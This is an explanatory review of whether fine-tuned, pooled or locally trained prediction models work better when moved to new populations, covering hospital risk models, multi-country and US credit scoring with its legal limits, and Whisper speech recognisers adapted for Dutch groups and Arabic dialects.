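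Missing blood tests explain part of the weak performance. The Vietnamese registry recorded only 14 of the 25 inputs in the English models. It lacked counts of eosinophils and basophils (two types of white blood cell), which had been especially useful in England. When the researchers restricted the English models to the shared inputs, AUROCs at the English trusts fell from roughly 0.86–0.89 in earlier work to 0.76–0.82. The further drop to below 0.6 in Vietnam must have other causes, unless the missing tests would have been more valuable there than in England.

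The researchers also tried to fill in the 11 missing test results for each Vietnamese patient by finding the most similar English patients on the 14 shared inputs and combining their values. This raised the unchanged model's AUROC only to 0.590 in Ho Chi Minh City and 0.522 in Hanoi. It improved the fine-tuned models by 1% to 3%, which was not statistically significant, although it produced the study's best score, 0.727. The filled-in values add no information about a patient beyond the shared inputs, and they bring in English patterns that may be wrong in Vietnam. Running the missing tests on a sample of local patients would show whether the tests are worth adding.

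### Cardiac arrest in Japan and Vietnam

A second transfer to Vietnam used even fewer patients. Researchers at Duke-NUS Medical School in Singapore and their collaborators adapted a model that predicts whether patients will recover brain function after a cardiac arrest outside hospital. The original was developed with data from 46,918 patients in Japan, and they adapted it with data from 243 patients in Vietnam. Duke-NUS's *AI tools improve diagnostics and patient outcome prediction in resource-limited healthcare settings* (2026) reports that the adapted model correctly distinguished high-risk from low-risk patients about 80% of the time, compared with 46% for the original.

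That description fits an AUROC that rose from 0.46 to 0.80, which would mean the original model was no better than guessing. An improvement this large is unlikely to be due to chance, but the exact score is uncertain. If the test had included 100 patients, ten of whom recovered well, an AUROC of 0.80 would have a 95% interval of roughly 0.63 to 0.97.

The announcement makes a strong case for adapting the model instead of using it unchanged. But it doesn't compare the adapted model with one trained only on the Vietnamese patients, so it doesn't show how much the 46,918 Japanese records contributed. A simple regression with a few well-known predictors, such as the patient's age and how soon the heart restarted, might also do reasonably well on a small cohort. Liu Nan, the study's senior author, concludes that models need not be rebuilt from scratch for every new setting. This is plausible when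 local data are so scarce, but supporting it requires a comparison with a model trained only on local data.

### Liver cancer outside the United States

Fine-tuning can lose its advantage when there is far more local data. In *LIRIC predicts Hepatocellular Carcinoma risk in the diverse U.S. population*, Jia, Gu and colleagues developed models that predict the most common form of liver cancer from routine health records. Screening usually targets people with cirrhosis (scarring of the liver), so it misses patients who develop cancer without a recorded cirrhosis diagnosis.

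*Your Clinical AI Works in the U.S.*, by TriNetX, describes the results of a later study that tested the neural network version abroad. TriNetX took part in the research and runs the health records network that supplied the data, so it has a commercial interest in showing the value of local retraining. The American data covered 46,679 people with liver cancer and about 1.1 million without it. Data from Brazil, Colombia, Georgia, India and Taiwan covered 5,992 people with the cancer and another 1.1 million without.

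The model had an AUROC of 0.93 in the United States and 0.84 in the other five countries. After the researchers retrained the American model on data from those countries, it reached 0.92. Models trained only on non-American data reached 0.94. TriNetX attributes the original drop in performance to differences in the causes of liver disease, in risk factors, and in how hospitals screen patients and keep records.

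The results are encouraging for both approaches, but they combine five very different countries. An average of 0.92 could hide a poor result in one of them, just as the blood clot model's average calibration hid large differences between populations. TriNetX also gives no calibration results for the retrained model, which matter because screening selects people above a particular risk. At one threshold in the United States, 70 people had to be screened to find each cancer.

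### Deaths in Spain and the United Kingdom

The largest study, *Is fine-tuning useful in EHR-based prediction models?* (Carrasco-Ribelles, Cabrera-Bean and colleagues, 2025), found a much bigger shortfall. It used electronic health records (EHRs) from 1,456,052 people in Spain and 1,507,736 in the United Kingdom, all aged 65 or older, to predict death within a year. The researchers trained a model in each country, tested it in the other, and then fine-tuned it on the other country's data.

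When the models were moved to a new country, their performance changed by between -10.9% and +39.5%. Fine-tuning improved performance there by 1.8% to 15.5% and improved calibration, but the fine-tuned models still performed 14% to 20% worse than models trained in that country from the start.

The study's abstract gives these percentages without naming the measure, so the shortfall is hard to judge. The group's earlier paper on the Spanish model, *Development of Attention-based Prediction Models for All-cause Mortality* (2025), allows a rough estimate. It reports an AUROC of 0.905 in Spain. A fine-tuned British model that fell 14% to 20% below that figure would have an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.78, which would be a serious loss. The paper also reports the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure that combines the share of deaths detected with the share of flagged patients who die. The same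 shortfall would reduce it from 0.790 to between 0.63 and 0.68.

The 39.5% rise probably occurred when the British model was moved to Spain, because none of the Spanish model's published scores could rise that much without exceeding the maximum of 1. If so, the British model scored below 0.72 in Britain on whichever measure rose. A model can do better abroad because the records there are more complete or the outcome is easier to predict, and still do worse than a model trained on those records.

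It is odd that the fine-tuned models did not catch up after training on more than a million local patients. One possible reason is that the training was too short to undo what they had learned in Spain. CPRD, the British database of general practice records that supplied the UK data, published a plan for the project in which the researchers would train the Spanish models "for a few more epochs" on British patients. The fine-tuned models also kept relying on the same main variables, as one would expect if the extra training had changed them little.

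The Spanish model's inputs may have made it harder to transfer to another country. It used 248 variables for each person, including yearly counts of consultations, laboratory tests and clinical measurements. A yearly blood test might be routine in one country and a sign of suspected disease in the other. The network processes each person's history year by year, so fine-tuning would have to change how it combines hundreds of such signals over time.

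The study by Carrasco-Ribelles and colleagues suggests that their particular fine-tuning procedure fell short, but it does not show whether longer training, a higher learning rate or new input layers would have closed the gap. Their broader conclusion, that fine-tuning may need further development before it suits this kind of record, is therefore less well supported.

### Models pre-trained on health records

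Some developers now share foundation models for health records, which learn from large numbers of patient histories before anyone chooses an outcome to predict. Such a model might learn to predict the next diagnosis, test or prescription in a record. It then turns each patient's history into a list of numbers, which a hospital uses to train a small classifier for an outcome such as readmission.

A new hospital can therefore adapt the model either by fine-tuning it on patients with known outcomes, as in the studies above, or by continuing the pre-training on all its records, which requires no outcome labels. Continued pre-training could be valuable for rare diseases, where a hospital may have 100,000 records but only 50 cases.

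Pre-trained models can still transfer poorly between hospitals. In *FMs for EHRs*, Burkhart and colleagues (2025) studied models trained on MIMIC, a collection of records from a Boston hospital. Classifiers built on such a model sometimes became much less accurate on another hospital system's data. Fine-tuning helped limit the loss, even when a substantial share of the new records looked abnormal compared with the original data.

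### How far local sample size explains the disagreement

The table orders the comparisons between fine-tuned and locally trained models by how much local data was available for fine-tuning. It measures the amount of data by the number of patients in the smaller outcome group, because a model learns little about a disease from data with few cases, however many healthy people are included. The counts for Vietnam assume that the earliest patients had COVID-19 at the same rate as the rest.

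| Place and outcome | Cases in the smaller outcome group | Fine-tuned AUROC minus local AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Bedfordshire, COVID-19 | about 40 | +0.023 |
| Ho Chi Minh City, COVID-19 | about 90 | +0.043 |
| Hanoi, COVID-19 | about 110 | −0.012 |
| Birmingham, COVID-19 | about 130 | −0.023 |
| Oxford, COVID-19 | about 280 | −0.005 |
| Portsmouth, COVID-19 | about 590 | −0.013 |
| Five countries, liver cancer | up to 5,992 | −0.02 |

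Fine-tuning did better than local models in the two places with the fewest cases and worse everywhere else, and the Spanish and British result fits this pattern. But the table does not establish a dividing line at 100 cases, because most of the differences are small and the local models in the English trusts used twice as many cases as the fine-tuned ones. If both had used the same data, the trend might be weaker, or local models might overtake fine-tuning only at a larger number of cases.

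A simple calculation shows why sample size should matter, and why it can't be the whole explanation. Suppose the task is to estimate one coefficient. The source population gives a precise value, but it is wrong for the target population by d. An estimate from n local cases is right on average but has a variance of v/n. Fine-tuning moves a fraction γ of the way from the first estimate to the second, so its expected squared error is

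(1 − γ)²d² + γ²v/n

With d = 1 and v = 100, the errors are as follows:

| Local cases | Imported value, unchanged | Local estimate alone | Fine-tuning that stops halfway (γ = 0.5) | Fine-tuning that stops at the best point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.275 | 0.091 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.25 | 0.001 |

With 50 local cases, even stopping fine-tuning at a bad time gives a better result than either the imported value or the local estimate. With 100,000 cases, stopping halfway leaves an error 250 times that of the local estimate. Fine-tuning that stops at the best point is never worse than starting from scratch, but it loses its advantage as local data accumulate.

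If a fine-tuned model performs much worse than a locally trained one on a big dataset, the cause is therefore probably something other than the amount of data. Training may have ended too early, the learning rate may have been too small, or the imported network may have been difficult to adjust. A real network has many weights that affect one another, so more steps don't guarantee that it will reach the solution a new network would find. Developers with plenty of local data should treat the locally trained model as the standard and check whether longer fine-tuning matches it.

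The benefit of adapting a model also depends on how similar the two populations are. Among the English trusts, the imported models were already close to the best available, so no method could improve on them much. In Vietnam, the Oxford model was nearly useless unchanged, but in Ho Chi Minh City, training from its weights still worked better than training from random ones. A model that performs poorly at a new site may therefore still be worth fine-tuning.

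None of these studies varied the amount of local data while keeping everything else the same. The Spanish and British records would be ideal for this. Researchers could fine-tune the Spanish model on 300, 3,000, 30,000 and 300,000 British patients, train new models on the same patients, and continue training both until the validation loss stopped falling. If fine-tuning did better with 300 patients and the two methods did equally well with 300,000, sample size would explain most of the disagreement. If the fine-tuned model still did worse with 300,000, the cause would be what it had learned from the Spanish data.

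## One credit model for several countries or one for each

A lender that operates in several countries can fit a separate model for each, or pool the records and fit a single model. In a country with few records, chance patterns can distort a separate model. A pooled model has more data, but it may be systematically wrong for a country that differs from the others. Statisticians use "variance" for the error due to chance and "bias" for the systematic error.

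### How many local records are enough

The trade-off is easiest to see with a single number. Suppose 5% of borrowers default in the source country and 7% in the target country, and the lender has so many source records that it knows the 5% almost exactly. If it assumes that 5% will also default in the target country, its squared error is

(0.07 − 0.05)² = 0.0004

The lender could instead use the default rate among n borrowers in the target country. That estimate is right on average but varies by chance, and its expected squared error is

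0.07 × 0.93 / n = 0.0651 / n

The two errors are equal when n is 0.0651 / 0.0004 = 162.75, so the local estimate does better from 163 records upwards. Only about 11 of those 163 borrowers would have defaulted. The more alike the countries are, the more records the local estimate needs before it does better. The break-even point would be about 564 records if the target country's default rate were 6%, and about 36 if it were 10%.

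A lender can't work out this break-even point without knowing the target country's default rate, which is what it wants to estimate. The formula also assumes that borrowers default independently of one another, but a recession can make many default at once, so 163 records from a single year may give a misleading estimate. Finally, the calculation covers only one default rate, while a credit model estimates many numbers. If the lender wanted a separate rate for each of 20 kinds of borrower, and each rate was 5% in the original country and 7% in the target country, it would need 163 borrowers of each kind, or 3,260 in all.

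The lender can also combine the two estimates. With 163 local records, the average of the source rate and the local rate has half the expected squared error of either one alone. Pooling the records doesn't achieve this, because the source country usually supplies far more of them. With 10,000 source borrowers and 163 local ones, the pooled default rate is 5.03%, so the local borrowers barely affect it. One remedy is to add a country indicator, an input that gives each country its own baseline, like the national death rates in the breast cancer model described earlier.

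### One retail card in three countries

*Credit Scoring in the Context of the European Integration*, by Andreeva, Ansell and Crook, compared pooled and national models for holders of the same retail card in Belgium, the Netherlands and Germany. The customers had applied between November 1998 and December 1999. The researchers counted an account as bad if the customer was at least two months behind on payments at any time up to November 2000, because the more usual threshold of three months gave them too few bad accounts. They trained the models on 70% of the accounts and tested them on the other 54,906.

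The data on applicants included 38 items in Belgium, 60 in the Netherlands and 75 in Germany. Only 16 were common to all three countries, including age, marital status, occupation, the price of the goods and whether the applicant had a home telephone. The researchers fitted logistic regressions to these 16 variables, first for all three countries together and then for each separately. They also fitted national models that could use all the items available in each country. The table gives the AUROC of each model in each country.

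| Model | Belgium | Netherlands | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, shared variables | 0.701 | 0.777 | 0.731 |
| Pooled, with a country indicator | 0.705 | 0.778 | 0.729 |
| National, shared variables | 0.707 | 0.780 | 0.739 |
| National, all local variables | 0.722 | 0.800 | 0.789 |

Fitting the weights separately in each country raised the AUROC by only 0.003 to 0.008 over the basic pooled model. Chance could account for some of this, since an AUROC from a test set the size of Belgium's is uncertain by about 0.02 either way. The country indicator made little difference. It adds the same amount to everybody's score in a country, so it can change the ranking there only by altering the other coefficients.

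A shortage of data doesn't explain why the national models gained so little. Judging by the proportions in the test set, the training data contained more than 2,000 bad accounts in Belgium, about 6,000 in Germany and nearly 8,000 in the Netherlands. That was enough for a national model to learn quite different weights if these had improved its predictions.

Adding local variables helped considerably more, by 0.015 in Belgium, 0.020 in the Netherlands and 0.050 in Germany. The German model gained 23 variables, eight of them from credit bureaus, which record how people have repaid other lenders. The Dutch model gained 13, including six from bureaus, and the Belgian model gained eight. Age and occupation can't show whether somebody recently missed payments on another loan, however well a model weights them. The anaemia models described earlier had a similar limitation.

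In practice, a lender would choose between a pooled model with the shared variables and national models with richer data. The pooled model performed worse than the national models by 0.021 in Belgium, 0.023 in the Netherlands and 0.058 in Germany. Andreeva and colleagues argue that European countries should harmonise the data they collect so that a pooled model could use more of it. They add that one model is cheaper to build and maintain than three.

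### Why different weights rank people alike

The national models did differ from one another. Occupation was the most important variable in Belgium, while the type of business an applicant worked in came first in the other two countries. Having a telephone ranked second in the Netherlands and eighth in Belgium. But most variables were related to risk in the same way everywhere. In all three countries, single applicants were the riskiest, married and widowed ones were the safest, and homeowners were better risks than tenants.

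Andreeva and colleagues attribute the pooled model's success partly to the flat maximum effect: a linear model's accuracy barely changes over a wide range of weights around the best ones. Suppose a score adds two equally useful inputs, measured on the same scale. If the lender doubles the weight on one input, the new score has a correlation of 0.95 with the old one when the inputs are independent, and 0.98 when the inputs have a correlation of 0.5 with each other. The two scores can rank two applicants differently only if each applicant is better on one of the inputs.

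Reversing the sign of one weight does much more damage, leaving the new score uncorrelated with the old one. A pooled model is therefore risky when a trait that predicts repayment in one country predicts default in another. Home ownership could be such a trait if homeowners in one country had mostly taken on mortgages they couldn't afford.

### Who gets a different decision

Two models with nearly equal AUROCs can still make different decisions about the same person. The researchers set the cut-offs so that, in each country, each model rejected as many people as had turned out to be bad customers. The pooled and national models then differed on 7.7% of Belgians, 5.5% of the Dutch and 5.6% of Germans. In Belgium, the national model rejected 923 people, and the pooled model would have accepted about a third of them.

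The choice between national and pooled models determined whether some applicants got a card, but it had almost no effect on the lender. Across the three countries, the national models caught 2,419 of the 6,881 bad accounts and the pooled model caught 2,388. Most people whose decision changed were presumably close to the cut-off, where applicants are about equally risky, so accepting one instead of another hardly changes the number of defaults.

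In Belgium, people accepted only by the national model had a median age of 25, compared with 29 for those accepted only by the pooled model. They were also more likely to live with their parents (36% compared with 26%) or be self-employed (12% compared with 7%). The pooled model favoured people who were divorced, worked in industry or rented a flat.

Andreeva and colleagues also report that the pooled model caught more bad accounts than the national ones, 2,494 compared with 2,383, when both rejected 10% of good customers. This result is unreliable because the Belgian figures are inconsistent. At one cut-off, the Belgian model rejects 667 good customers and catches 256 bad ones. At a stricter one, it rejects 694 good customers but reportedly catches only 118 bad ones, which is impossible if both cut-offs use the same scores. If the stricter cut-off actually caught at least 256, the national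 models would have caught more bad accounts in total than the pooled model.

### How far the European result extends

The three countries are neighbours with similar economies, and Andreeva and colleagues warn that the result might not hold for a pair such as Ireland and Italy. They cite a 1997 study by Platts and Howe in which a single European scorecard predicted less well than national ones. The pooled model was also trained on thousands of customers from each country where the researchers tested it, so its success does not show that a lender could use it in a fourth country without local data. All the customers had passed an earlier credit check, so the study does not show how well the model would predict for applicants who failed one.

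The data are also more than 25 years old. Having a home telephone was among the strongest predictors in the Netherlands, but it would predict little now that many people have only a mobile. Credit bureaus and lenders hold far more information than in 1999, which might make national models more valuable, or make pooling easier if countries now collect similar data.

More recently, Didkovskyi, Jean and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Domain Behavioral Credit Modeling*, trained a model to predict default on data from Experian, a credit bureau, and tested it on data from the Bank of Italy. They present it as potentially useful across datasets. But they tested transfer between data sources, not necessarily between countries, so their study can't settle whether the European result still holds.

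### Separate models for groups of Americans

The same choice arises within a country when a credit score is less accurate for one group than for another. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, studied Americans who applied for mortgages between 2009 and 2016. VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, had an AUROC of 0.863 for non-minority applicants and 0.805 for minority applicants. The AUROC was 0.787 for the quarter of applicants with the lowest incomes and 0.868 for the rest.

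Mortgage records show only how accepted applicants repaid, so Blattner and Nelson checked whether each applicant, accepted or not, fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan in the following two years. This works for most people because about 91% of rejected applicants had some other credit. But it is an imperfect substitute, since among people with mortgages, only 42% of those who fell seriously behind on other debts also fell seriously behind on the mortgage.

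The researchers then built their own models to find out why the score was less accurate for some groups. One possibility was that a model trained mainly on better-off white borrowers had learned a pattern that didn't fit other people. If so, training a separate model for each group or giving the groups equal weight in a pooled model should help. They trained several kinds of model on 364,979 applicants, of whom about 23% belonged to minorities and 28% had low incomes. The table gives the AUROCs for XGBoost, their most accurate model, which used 219 variables from credit reports.

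| Training | Non-minority | Minority | Higher income | Low income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pooled model | 0.887 | 0.840 | 0.891 | 0.814 |
| Separate models | 0.887 | 0.839 | 0.888 | 0.814 |
| Separate models, equal sample sizes | 0.884 | 0.839 | 0.889 | 0.814 |
| Pooled model, groups weighted equally | 0.886 | 0.840 | 0.888 | 0.812 |

Neither remedy made the model more accurate for minority or low-income applicants. Separate models shrank the income gap slightly, from 0.077 to 0.074, but only because the model for higher-income people got worse. Results were much the same for a simple logistic regression with 35 variables, where separate models raised the AUROC for minorities from 0.786 to 0.787.

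Variance is an unlikely explanation, because the minority sample contained over 80,000 people and cutting the non-minority sample to the same size lowered that group's AUROC by only 0.003. More plausibly, the relation between credit records and default was similar in both groups, so the pooled model had little bias for a separate model to remove. Blattner and Nelson found that the same variables drove the separate models' predictions in much the same way.

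### What a thin credit file leaves out

Much of the gap came from the credit files themselves. VantageScore's AUROC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts on file and 0.85 for those with 10 to 14. Minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two accounts, and a separate model can't supply the repayment history missing from their files.

To measure how much this mattered, Blattner and Nelson sorted applicants into nine types by the length of their file, their past defaults and whether they had a mortgage. They then calculated how large the gap would be if the groups differed only in their mix of types, with the score equally accurate for both groups within each type. The mix accounted for 0.025 of the 0.054 gap between minority and other applicants, or 46%, and for 53% of the gap between income groups.

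Thin files explain only part of this. The researchers called a file thin if it had fewer than nine accounts over the person's lifetime or less than ten years of history. About 43% of minority applicants had thin files, compared with 30% of others. Around 15% of each group had thin files without any defaults. The difference lay mainly in thin files with a serious default, which 24% of minority applicants had, compared with 11% of others. The score was especially poor at ranking these people by risk, with an AUROC of under 0.7.

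The other half of the gap is harder to explain. Among people with thin files and no past defaults, the AUROC was 0.827 for non-minority applicants and 0.752 for minority applicants. Adding records of payday loans, which ordinary credit reports leave out, did not help. Blattner and Nelson suspect that minority and low-income borrowers have less stable incomes, which would make their defaults harder to predict from any credit file, but their evidence is only suggestive.

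The study could understate the benefit of separate models. Blattner and Nelson guessed who belonged to a minority from names and addresses and put all minorities in one category. Wrong guesses make the two groups look more alike, and averaging could hide a small group with an unusual pattern. Still, even a perfect model for each group would not supply the missing records. In a simulation of the mortgage market, making credit scores equally precise for everyone cut the difference in approval rates by up to half. Better data could therefore help a great deal, whereas the lower cut-offs described earlier add no information about applicants.

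### Immigrants who arrive with blank files

Immigrants are an extreme case, because American credit bureaus generally can't see how they repaid loans abroad. A 40-year-old who moves to the US after paying off a mortgage in Canada starts with the same blank file as a teenager. *Immigration and Credit in America* (Cookson, Guttman-Kenney and Mullins, 2025) followed just over 6 million people born between 1975 and 1987 through US credit records from 2000 to 2024. The study identified immigrants by the age at which people received a Social Security number, since most people born in the country get one in childhood. The sample included 344,261 people who received theirs between ages 21 and 29.

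Immigrants got credit scores quickly. Of those who arrived at 22, about 30% had a score at that age and more than 80% had one by 26. Immigrants also had higher scores than other people, averaging 661 points versus 626 at age 30 and 699 versus 660 at age 40. At every age in the study, immigrants with credit cards were less likely to fall seriously behind on payments.

Even so, by age 37 immigrants were about 10 percentage points less likely than others to have had a car loan and 2 points less likely to have had a mortgage. Within about five years they were as likely as others to have a credit card, but some groups took up to a decade to reach the same total credit limit.

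Cookson and colleagues compared immigrants born in the same year who had arrived one year apart, to isolate the effect of time in the country. Thirteen years later, the later arrivals were still 0.9 percentage points less likely to have had a mortgage. A shorter credit history may be the reason, but the researchers don't claim the comparison proves it. Someone who arrives earlier also has an extra year of American wages and of learning how the system works. Some immigrants may prefer to pay cash for a car, or may leave the country before they would have bought a house. The researchers also counted people who immigrated as children as non-immigrants and left out anyone without a Social Security number.

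A separate American model for immigrants would not help on the day they arrive, because they would have no American repayment history for it to use. The missing information is in another country's records, and Cookson and colleagues describe several attempts to use it. When American Express cardholders abroad apply for an American card, the company considers how they have repaid. Nova Credit and some of the big credit bureaus are building services that fetch foreign credit histories and convert them into a form that local lenders can read.

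The providers may be right that they can make a foreign credit history useful to a lender, but converting a file's format doesn't show that it predicts repayment after a move. Suppose 4% of people with a certain score default in India, but only 2% of those with the same score default after moving to the United States. A conversion that matched the Indian figure would make these immigrants look twice as risky as they are. If the scores still ranked immigrants correctly by risk, recalibration could correct this, but the provider would need to know how a sample of immigrants had repaid their American loans. Cookson and colleagues didn't test any of these services, and the high average scores in their study come from American records, so they aren't evidence that foreign scores predict repayment in the United States.

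### Legal limits on using origin

In the United States, lenders may not use national origin in a credit score. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, bars them from considering race, colour, religion, national origin or sex in any aspect of a credit transaction, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2017). The rule that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued in April 2026 left this ban in place. Age is the only protected trait that a statistically sound scoring system may use, and it may not count against elderly applicants, according to the official comments in the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026).

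Lenders therefore couldn't use the separate models for minorities that Blattner and Nelson built for research, since they would have to consider an applicant's race to choose the model. The results suggest that lenders would lose little accuracy by not using them. A separate model for people with thin files doesn't raise the same problem, because the length of a credit file is not a protected trait. But the 2026 rule forbids using a neutral criterion as a proxy if the lender designs or applies it intending to favour or disadvantage a protected group.

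This law treats immigration status and national origin separately. An official comment, reproduced in BankersOnline's *Are you talking about ECOA 1002.6?*, allows a lender to distinguish between a permanent resident and somebody on a student visa, because the difference could affect its ability to collect the debt. The comment adds that refusing credit to a non-citizen is not in itself discrimination by national origin. A lender could therefore consider an applicant's temporary visa, but could not score Mexican and Canadian applicants differently because of where they came from.

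A model that never uses origin can still disadvantage immigrants, for instance by rewarding a long American credit history. The 2026 rule ended liability for such effects under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued in October 2026 to overturn this and other parts of the rule (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). It was the second such lawsuit (Law360, *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*). States can also set their own standards. New Jersey has a rule against policies with discriminatory effects, and mortgage lenders have challenged that rule in federal court (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

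When Andreeva and colleagues wrote their paper, they thought one could read anti-discrimination law as permitting only a pooled model in the European Union, because national models treat people of different nationalities differently. They also warned that a model could be legal in one member state and illegal in another.

American rules explicitly allow lenders to pool data. A new lender can start with a scoring system built from other lenders' data, and the system can still count as statistically sound, which permits it to use age. But under the CFPB's comments, the lender must validate the system on its own customers once it has the data, and adjust it if it no longer predicts their risk.

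## Pooled and specialised speech recognisers for accents and dialects

Developers of speech recognition face the same trade-off as lenders. A model for one accent can learn its particular sounds, but it has fewer recordings to learn from than a pooled model. For both kinds, most developers start from a large pretrained recogniser such as OpenAI's Whisper, so even their specialised models share most of their training.

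### How developers adapt a recogniser

Whisper's encoder turns up to 30 seconds of sound into lists of numbers, and its decoder uses these to write the transcript one piece of text at a time. OpenAI trained the large-v2 version on 680,000 hours of speech. A developer adapts it by fine-tuning it on recordings from the target population, paired with correct transcripts.

Full fine-tuning changes all the model's weights. The alternative is an adapter, a small set of added weights that the developer trains while the original ones stay fixed. In the most common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a matrix of original weights W becomes

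W′ = W + (α/r) × B × A

where A and B are the new matrices, r sets their size and α is a fixed scaling factor. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million weights. With r = 32, B is 1,000 by 32 and A is 32 by 1,000, so the adapter adds only 64,000.

A service can store one large model and switch between small adapters for different groups. This can be almost as accurate as fine-tuning the whole model for each group. *A Scalable Model Specialization Framework for Training and Inference using Submodels* (2022) compared full fine-tuning with small submodels for individual speakers with atypical speech, using a system that converts their speech into clearer speech. The average word error rate was 14.2% with full fine-tuning and 15.3% with submodels.

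### Four groups of Dutch speakers

In *Improving the Inclusivity of Dutch Speech Recognition by Fine-tuning Whisper*, Shekoufandeh, Boersma and van den Bosch (2025) fine-tuned Whisper on speech from children, older people and non-native speakers in the Netherlands. They had about 25 hours from native children and teenagers, 12 from each of two non-native groups, and nine from native speakers aged 65 and over. They divided each group's data into ten parts and tested on each part in turn. The table gives the average word error rate (WER).

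| Training data | Native children | Non-native children | Non-native adults | Native older people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Whisper unchanged) | 26.1% | 38.5% | 42.1% | 28.7% |
| Native children | 5.5% | 26.7% | 28.4% | 23.2% |
| Non-native children | 21.8% | 13.1% | 26.1% | 24.0% |
| Non-native adults | 24.3% | 27.6% | 14.0% | 24.1% |
| Native older people | 23.1% | 29.2% | 28.2% | 9.1% |
| All four groups | 5.0% | 10.9% | 14.0% | 10.0% |

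The pooled model was about as good as the specialist model for each group. Its advantage was clearest for non-native children, at 2.2 points, perhaps because they sound like native children in some ways and like non-native adults in others. It was 0.9 points worse for older people, but its results for them varied by about two points between tests, so this difference means little.

Training on one group also helped every other group. Fine-tuning on native children's speech cut the WER for non-native adults from 42.1% to 28.4%, although the two groups differ in age and accent. Shekoufandeh and colleagues suggest that the models were partly learning the style of the collection, which contains many short, spontaneous sentences.

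The very low error rates on a model's own group may be lower than they would be for new speakers. The paper doesn't describe splitting the data by speaker, so some speakers may appear in both the training and test data. This would lower the error rates of both the matching specialist and the pooled model, so it doesn't undermine the comparison between them, but it could exaggerate how much worse the other specialists are.

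Pooling also did well in a study of ten English accents. In *Benchmarking Fast Domain Adaptation for Unsupervised Speech Units*, San Roman, Khentout and colleagues (2026) adapted a small speech model with 8 to 15 hours of untranscribed speech per accent. They measured how often it confused similar sounds, such as "bap" and "bop", spoken by different people. The error rate was 16.1% without adaptation, 14.7% with a separate model for each accent, and 13.8% with one model for all ten. The joint model was better for every accent.

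With a method that adjusts the network's internal scaling to each accent, the joint model still had a lower average error rate than the specialist models (12.3% compared with 14.0%). However, the specialist was better for Russian accents (9.9% compared with 12.1%) and slightly better for Indian and American ones. The method requires knowing the speaker's accent, even with the joint model. These rates measure errors in telling sounds apart, which may not translate directly into word errors.

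### Eight Arabic dialects

In the Dutch study, every specialised model started from the original Whisper. A developer can instead train a pooled model first and then specialise it. Almajai (2026) tried this in *Itgan at NADI 2026 shared task*, for a competition to transcribe noisy, muffled recordings from eight Arab countries. The training data included 1,600 recordings from each country.

The organisers' unadapted baseline had an average WER of 80% across the eight countries on a development set used for comparing models. Almajai trained one LoRA adapter on data from all eight, which reduced the WER to 57.6%. A filter that cut off implausibly long transcripts reduced it further to 56.6%.

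Almajai then made eight copies of the pooled adapter and trained each further on recordings from a single country. With the same filter, these specialists reduced the average WER by another 1.9 points. The gain could have come from the extra training alone, so Almajai also trained a control for each specialist, starting from the same pooled adapter and using the same number of training steps, but with recordings from all eight countries.

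| Country | Steps | Change in WER, own country's data | Change in WER, pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algeria | 300 | −3.1 | −0.4 |
| Mauritania | 300 | −2.8 | +0.1 |
| Morocco | 300 | −2.2 | +0.6 |
| Egypt | 300 | −1.8 | 0.0 |
| Yemen | 100 | −2.0 | −0.4 |
| UAE | 100 | −1.6 | 0.0 |
| Palestine | 100 | −1.1 | +0.2 |
| Jordan | 100 | −0.6 | +0.2 |

The controls hardly changed the average, so the gain came from specialising. Jordan's gain was the only one that could easily be due to chance.

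In the two countries where Almajai tested both approaches, continuing from the pooled adapter worked better than training a new one only on local recordings. In Mauritania, the new adapter had a WER of 80.1%, compared with 76.2% for the pooled adapter and 73.3% for the specialist continued from it. In Algeria, the figures were 74.0%, 69.7% and 66.6%. The new adapters were trained for only three passes through their data and the pooled one for six, so longer training might have narrowed the gap.

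The Dutch and Arabic results are therefore compatible. In both, starting from the original Whisper and training on one group brought little or no advantage over pooling. The Arabic specialists did better because they started from the pooled adapter and kept what it had learned from the other dialects. Nobody has tried training a pooled adapter further on each Dutch group.

Specialising improved the recogniser only slightly, and it remained poor. Almajai's competition entry used specialised models for four countries and a larger Whisper model for the other four. Its WER on the final test was 57.1%, which placed it seventh of nine teams; the winner's was 43.2%. In a related task with mixed dialects, switching to the larger Whisper cut the WER by 3.8 points, twice the average gain from specialising.

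### When the software has to guess the dialect

Entrants in the competition knew which country each recording came from. A telephone service might not have this information, so it would need routing software to decide which specialist handles each recording. Choosing the wrong specialist can increase errors. On average, an Arabic specialist's WER was 1.4 points higher than the pooled adapter's on the seven dialects the specialist wasn't trained for.

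If the router sends a proportion p of recordings to the right specialist, the expected reduction in WER is

1.9p − 1.4(1 − p) = 3.3p − 1.4

This is positive when p is above 1.4/3.3, or about 42%. Below that, the service would do better to use the pooled adapter for everyone.

Almajai built a router by averaging the encoder's output over each recording and training a simple classifier on these averages. The router identified the right country 65% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. At that accuracy, the formula predicts a gain of about 0.75 points. The measured gain was 0.8 points, or 44% of the gain from perfect routing.

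The close match is partly luck, because the simple formula leaves out two complications that roughly cancel out. A more detailed calculation, which accounts for which countries the router confuses and how much each confusion reduces accuracy, predicts a gain of about 1.0. That is too high because the router tends to make mistakes on recordings that are hard to transcribe anyway.

The break-even point is an average, and it varies widely between countries. For Jordanian recordings, the right specialist lowers the WER by only 0.6 points and a wrong one raises it by 1.9 on average, so routing helps only if the router is right at least 76% of the time. The router was right for 57.5% of these recordings, and the WER rose from 48.7% to 49.5%. For Mauritanian recordings, the right specialist lowers the WER by 2.8 points and a wrong one raises it by only 0.5, so an accuracy of 16% would be enough.

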